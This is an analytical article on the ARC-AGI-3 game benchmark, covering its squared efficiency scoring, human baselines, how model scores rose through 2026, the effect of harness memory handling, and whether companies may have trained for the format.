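The foundation counts how many actions a model takes to finish each level and compares this with a human baseline. The formula for a level is S = min(1.15, h/a)², where h is the baseline and a is the model's number of actions. A model that takes 20 actions where people took 10 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. (The formula squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the text of the report says that a level can earn at most 115%.)

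Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. Another public game, ka59, has seven levels, so its weights add up to 28. Opus 4.7 finished only the first level, in 37 actions, and scored 2.04% for the game. That implies a level score of 2.04% × 28, or 57%, and a human baseline of about 28 actions, since (28/37)² is about 0.57. Even if Opus 4.7 had matched the baseline on that level, it would have scored only 1/28, or 3.6%, for the game.

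Critics can fairly say that this scale makes partial success look like failure. A model that finished every level of every game using twice as many actions as humans would score 25%. The foundation replies that the 50% a linear scale would give that model is too generous for such inefficient play.

A model with a very low score may have had some success, but not much. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, so every level it finishes earns at least 4%. A total of 0.5% therefore rules out finishing every game, even slowly. The model could still have beaten the first level of every game, because in a game with six levels, finishing only the first in three times the human number of actions earns about 0.5%.

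The foundation calls the effect of the cut-off on scores negligible. This is doubtful for weak models, because a model that always needed six times as many actions as a human would score 2.8% without the cut-off and 0% with it. The replays are better evidence than the scores that the early models didn't understand the games, rather than understanding them but playing slowly.

### What "humans score 100%" means

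ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) used the slogan "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people, usually out of about ten who tried, completed each game on their first attempt with no special training, so it is not an average score.

The foundation's counts for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts by human testers, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

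The foundation also chose the games to suit people. It tested 414 candidate games on members of the public and sent a game back to its designer if fewer than two of them could solve it. A set of games chosen because models could solve them and most people couldn't would make people look incapable. The foundation says it wants to find what people can still do and AI can't, so the games have to be easy for people. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the gap in March showed only that there were games people could solve and models couldn't, not how the two compare on games in general.

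The baseline for actions is also selective, because it is the median among people who completed the level and excludes everyone who gave up. For the last level of bp35, it is based on only two people. A model that beats this baseline has beaten a typical successful player, which is harder than beating a typical player.

The human testers had little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for each game they solved and had about 20 minutes per game, so it often made sense to press a few keys and see what happened. A model can think for any length of time before each move without losing points.

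Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player on each level. The foundation replaced this with the median because one lucky early choice could decide the best scores. The change, together with a higher cap on level scores, raised results by only about half a percentage point.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at the March launch, with 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better in spring, and ARC Prize studied 160 of their replays to find out why. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the official test, so the analysis of its reasoning comes from a separate run in which it was encouraged to explain itself.

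The most common failure was the one in cd82, where a model saw what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

The third failure was winning a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character, but the first level happened to be winnable despite this mistake. The second was not, because it required matching shapes and pushing things. Opus 4.7 concluded that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

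The two models also failed in different ways, which their scores of 0.43% and 0.18% don't measure. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right theory but moved on to others without acting on it.

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from the foundation's posts, ARC Prize's *Results* and a news article, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The next part explains the two harnesses.

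| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
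| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the Provider Adapter harness and at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. It acknowledges that this was true only of brute-force methods. Once a leading model understands a game, it generally uses about as many actions as a person.

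Not every model improved this much. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in October but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on the older puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn a game by playing it.

### A test that made models forget

At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. (Its 99.9% score came from a lower setting.) The harnesses differ mainly in how they handle a model's memory. The Standard harness is the same for every company. It carries a model's visible reply forward to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes, but it discards the private reasoning behind each move.

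OpenAI objected to this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its engineers found that the model had to work out the game again on every turn, because it could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

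In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, if evaluators report the settings and their cost. The foundation later adopted this approach in its Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use its maker's own way of keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations.

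The foundation still reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness puts companies on equal terms, and the foundation believes that a future general AI should be able to cope with it. But under it, a model that takes poor notes will look as if it can't learn. GPT-6 Astra took good, concise notes. In one game it recorded the player's position, load and direction as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It still did far worse than when it could keep its reasoning.

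The Provider Adapter score gives a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could also remember their thinking from one move to the next. With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so the harness affected the score much more than the reasoning effort setting did.

### Why the official test bars custom harnesses

Neither official harness contains advice about ARC-AGI-3. The foundation wants to measure how a model copes with unfamiliar games, and if someone who knows the games wrote the harness, the score would partly reflect that person's intelligence. The foundation has also published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a high score on those games can mean very little.

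An early test supports the rule. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and the foundation then tried it on the others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with and without it. The 97.1% depended on how well the harness suited tr87, so it was a poor guide to how the model would do on unseen games.

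The same caution applies to the result that Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in July in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and plan with it. If a model scored below 80% on a game, they ran the game again with a stronger model and kept the better score. The result shows that the July models could solve the public games with the right help, weeks before GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't show how they would have done on the private games.

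The prize competition allows purpose-built agents but tests them on hidden games. ARC Prize reported in summer that Tufa Labs, the company that won the first interim prize, had found that its model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised. Another prizewinner warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict the competition's ranking. Tufa Labs later won the final with 72.56%.

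*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a rival that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. It tests a guess about the rules with a short burst of actions, then records in a file whether the guess held. People wrote that routine in advance, but the system discovers the rules itself, much as the planner in F.E.A.R. found its own routes using actions that programmers had supplied. These scores show that a smaller model can learn many unseen games if its developers prepare it for this kind of game. They also weaken the argument that only a very general system could do well.

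### Could companies have trained for the format?

A company can prepare a model for the private games without seeing them, by generating thousands of similar games and training the model on those. Little in the private games would then be really new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Gemini 3 on these puzzles, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the benchmark uses. The foundation's instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark's name.

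The suspicion arose again with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 on Witness too, but far less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test couldn't identify what Anthropic had used for training.

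Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad game proves little, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring much lower overall. He added that the conventional puzzle may not have tested novelty. Both points are fair. Kamradt concluded that Ning's few examples aren't enough to judge how broad the improvement was, which would take detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

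The same question arises on a larger scale with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's best score in the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, but the rise was much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an index score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, against 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and finds that GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on programming.

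Special training would explain this mismatch, but so would the way people and models learn games. A player who half understands cd82 scores almost nothing, but can finish all six levels once they fully understand it. A modest improvement in general ability could therefore bring a model to full understanding in dozens of games at once, and the squared score would make the jump look even larger.

To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator could give GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra new games with hidden rules but no coloured grid, perhaps ones where the player controls and observes a machine through text, and let both models keep their memory between turns. Most of Astra's lead should disappear if it came mainly from practice with the grid format, so a lead of about the same size would rule out that practice as the main reason.

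### What the fast rise supports

The results are strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can work out the hidden rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by playing it. A model could not have recited solutions to the private games unless someone had leaked them. GPT-6 Astra also used about half as many actions as the baseline, so it was not finding solutions by trying everything. This is a general capability for individual games, by the definition in the opening section, but it is less certain that the type of game was also new to the model.

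Taking the March scores as proof that language models can't learn from experience was, at least in part, an error of under-attribution. Replays show that the models of spring 2026 did misunderstand the games, but the official harness was also erasing their reasoning. In OpenAI's experiment, this erasure lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, by nearly two thirds on the public games. Nobody has published the same comparison for the models tested in March.

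The foundation chose to measure efficiency only in actions, so the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out cost. This makes comparison with people simple but ignores how much computing a model uses. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it.

The foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a model had reached human-level general intelligence, and it repeated this when GPT-6 Astra nearly achieved one. Marcus agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that the model built explicit descriptions of each game's rules, as he had long argued AI should, but wrote that the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

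The games can't settle that, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. In ARC-AGI-3, a designer had put a solution into every level, and the player only had to find it. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.
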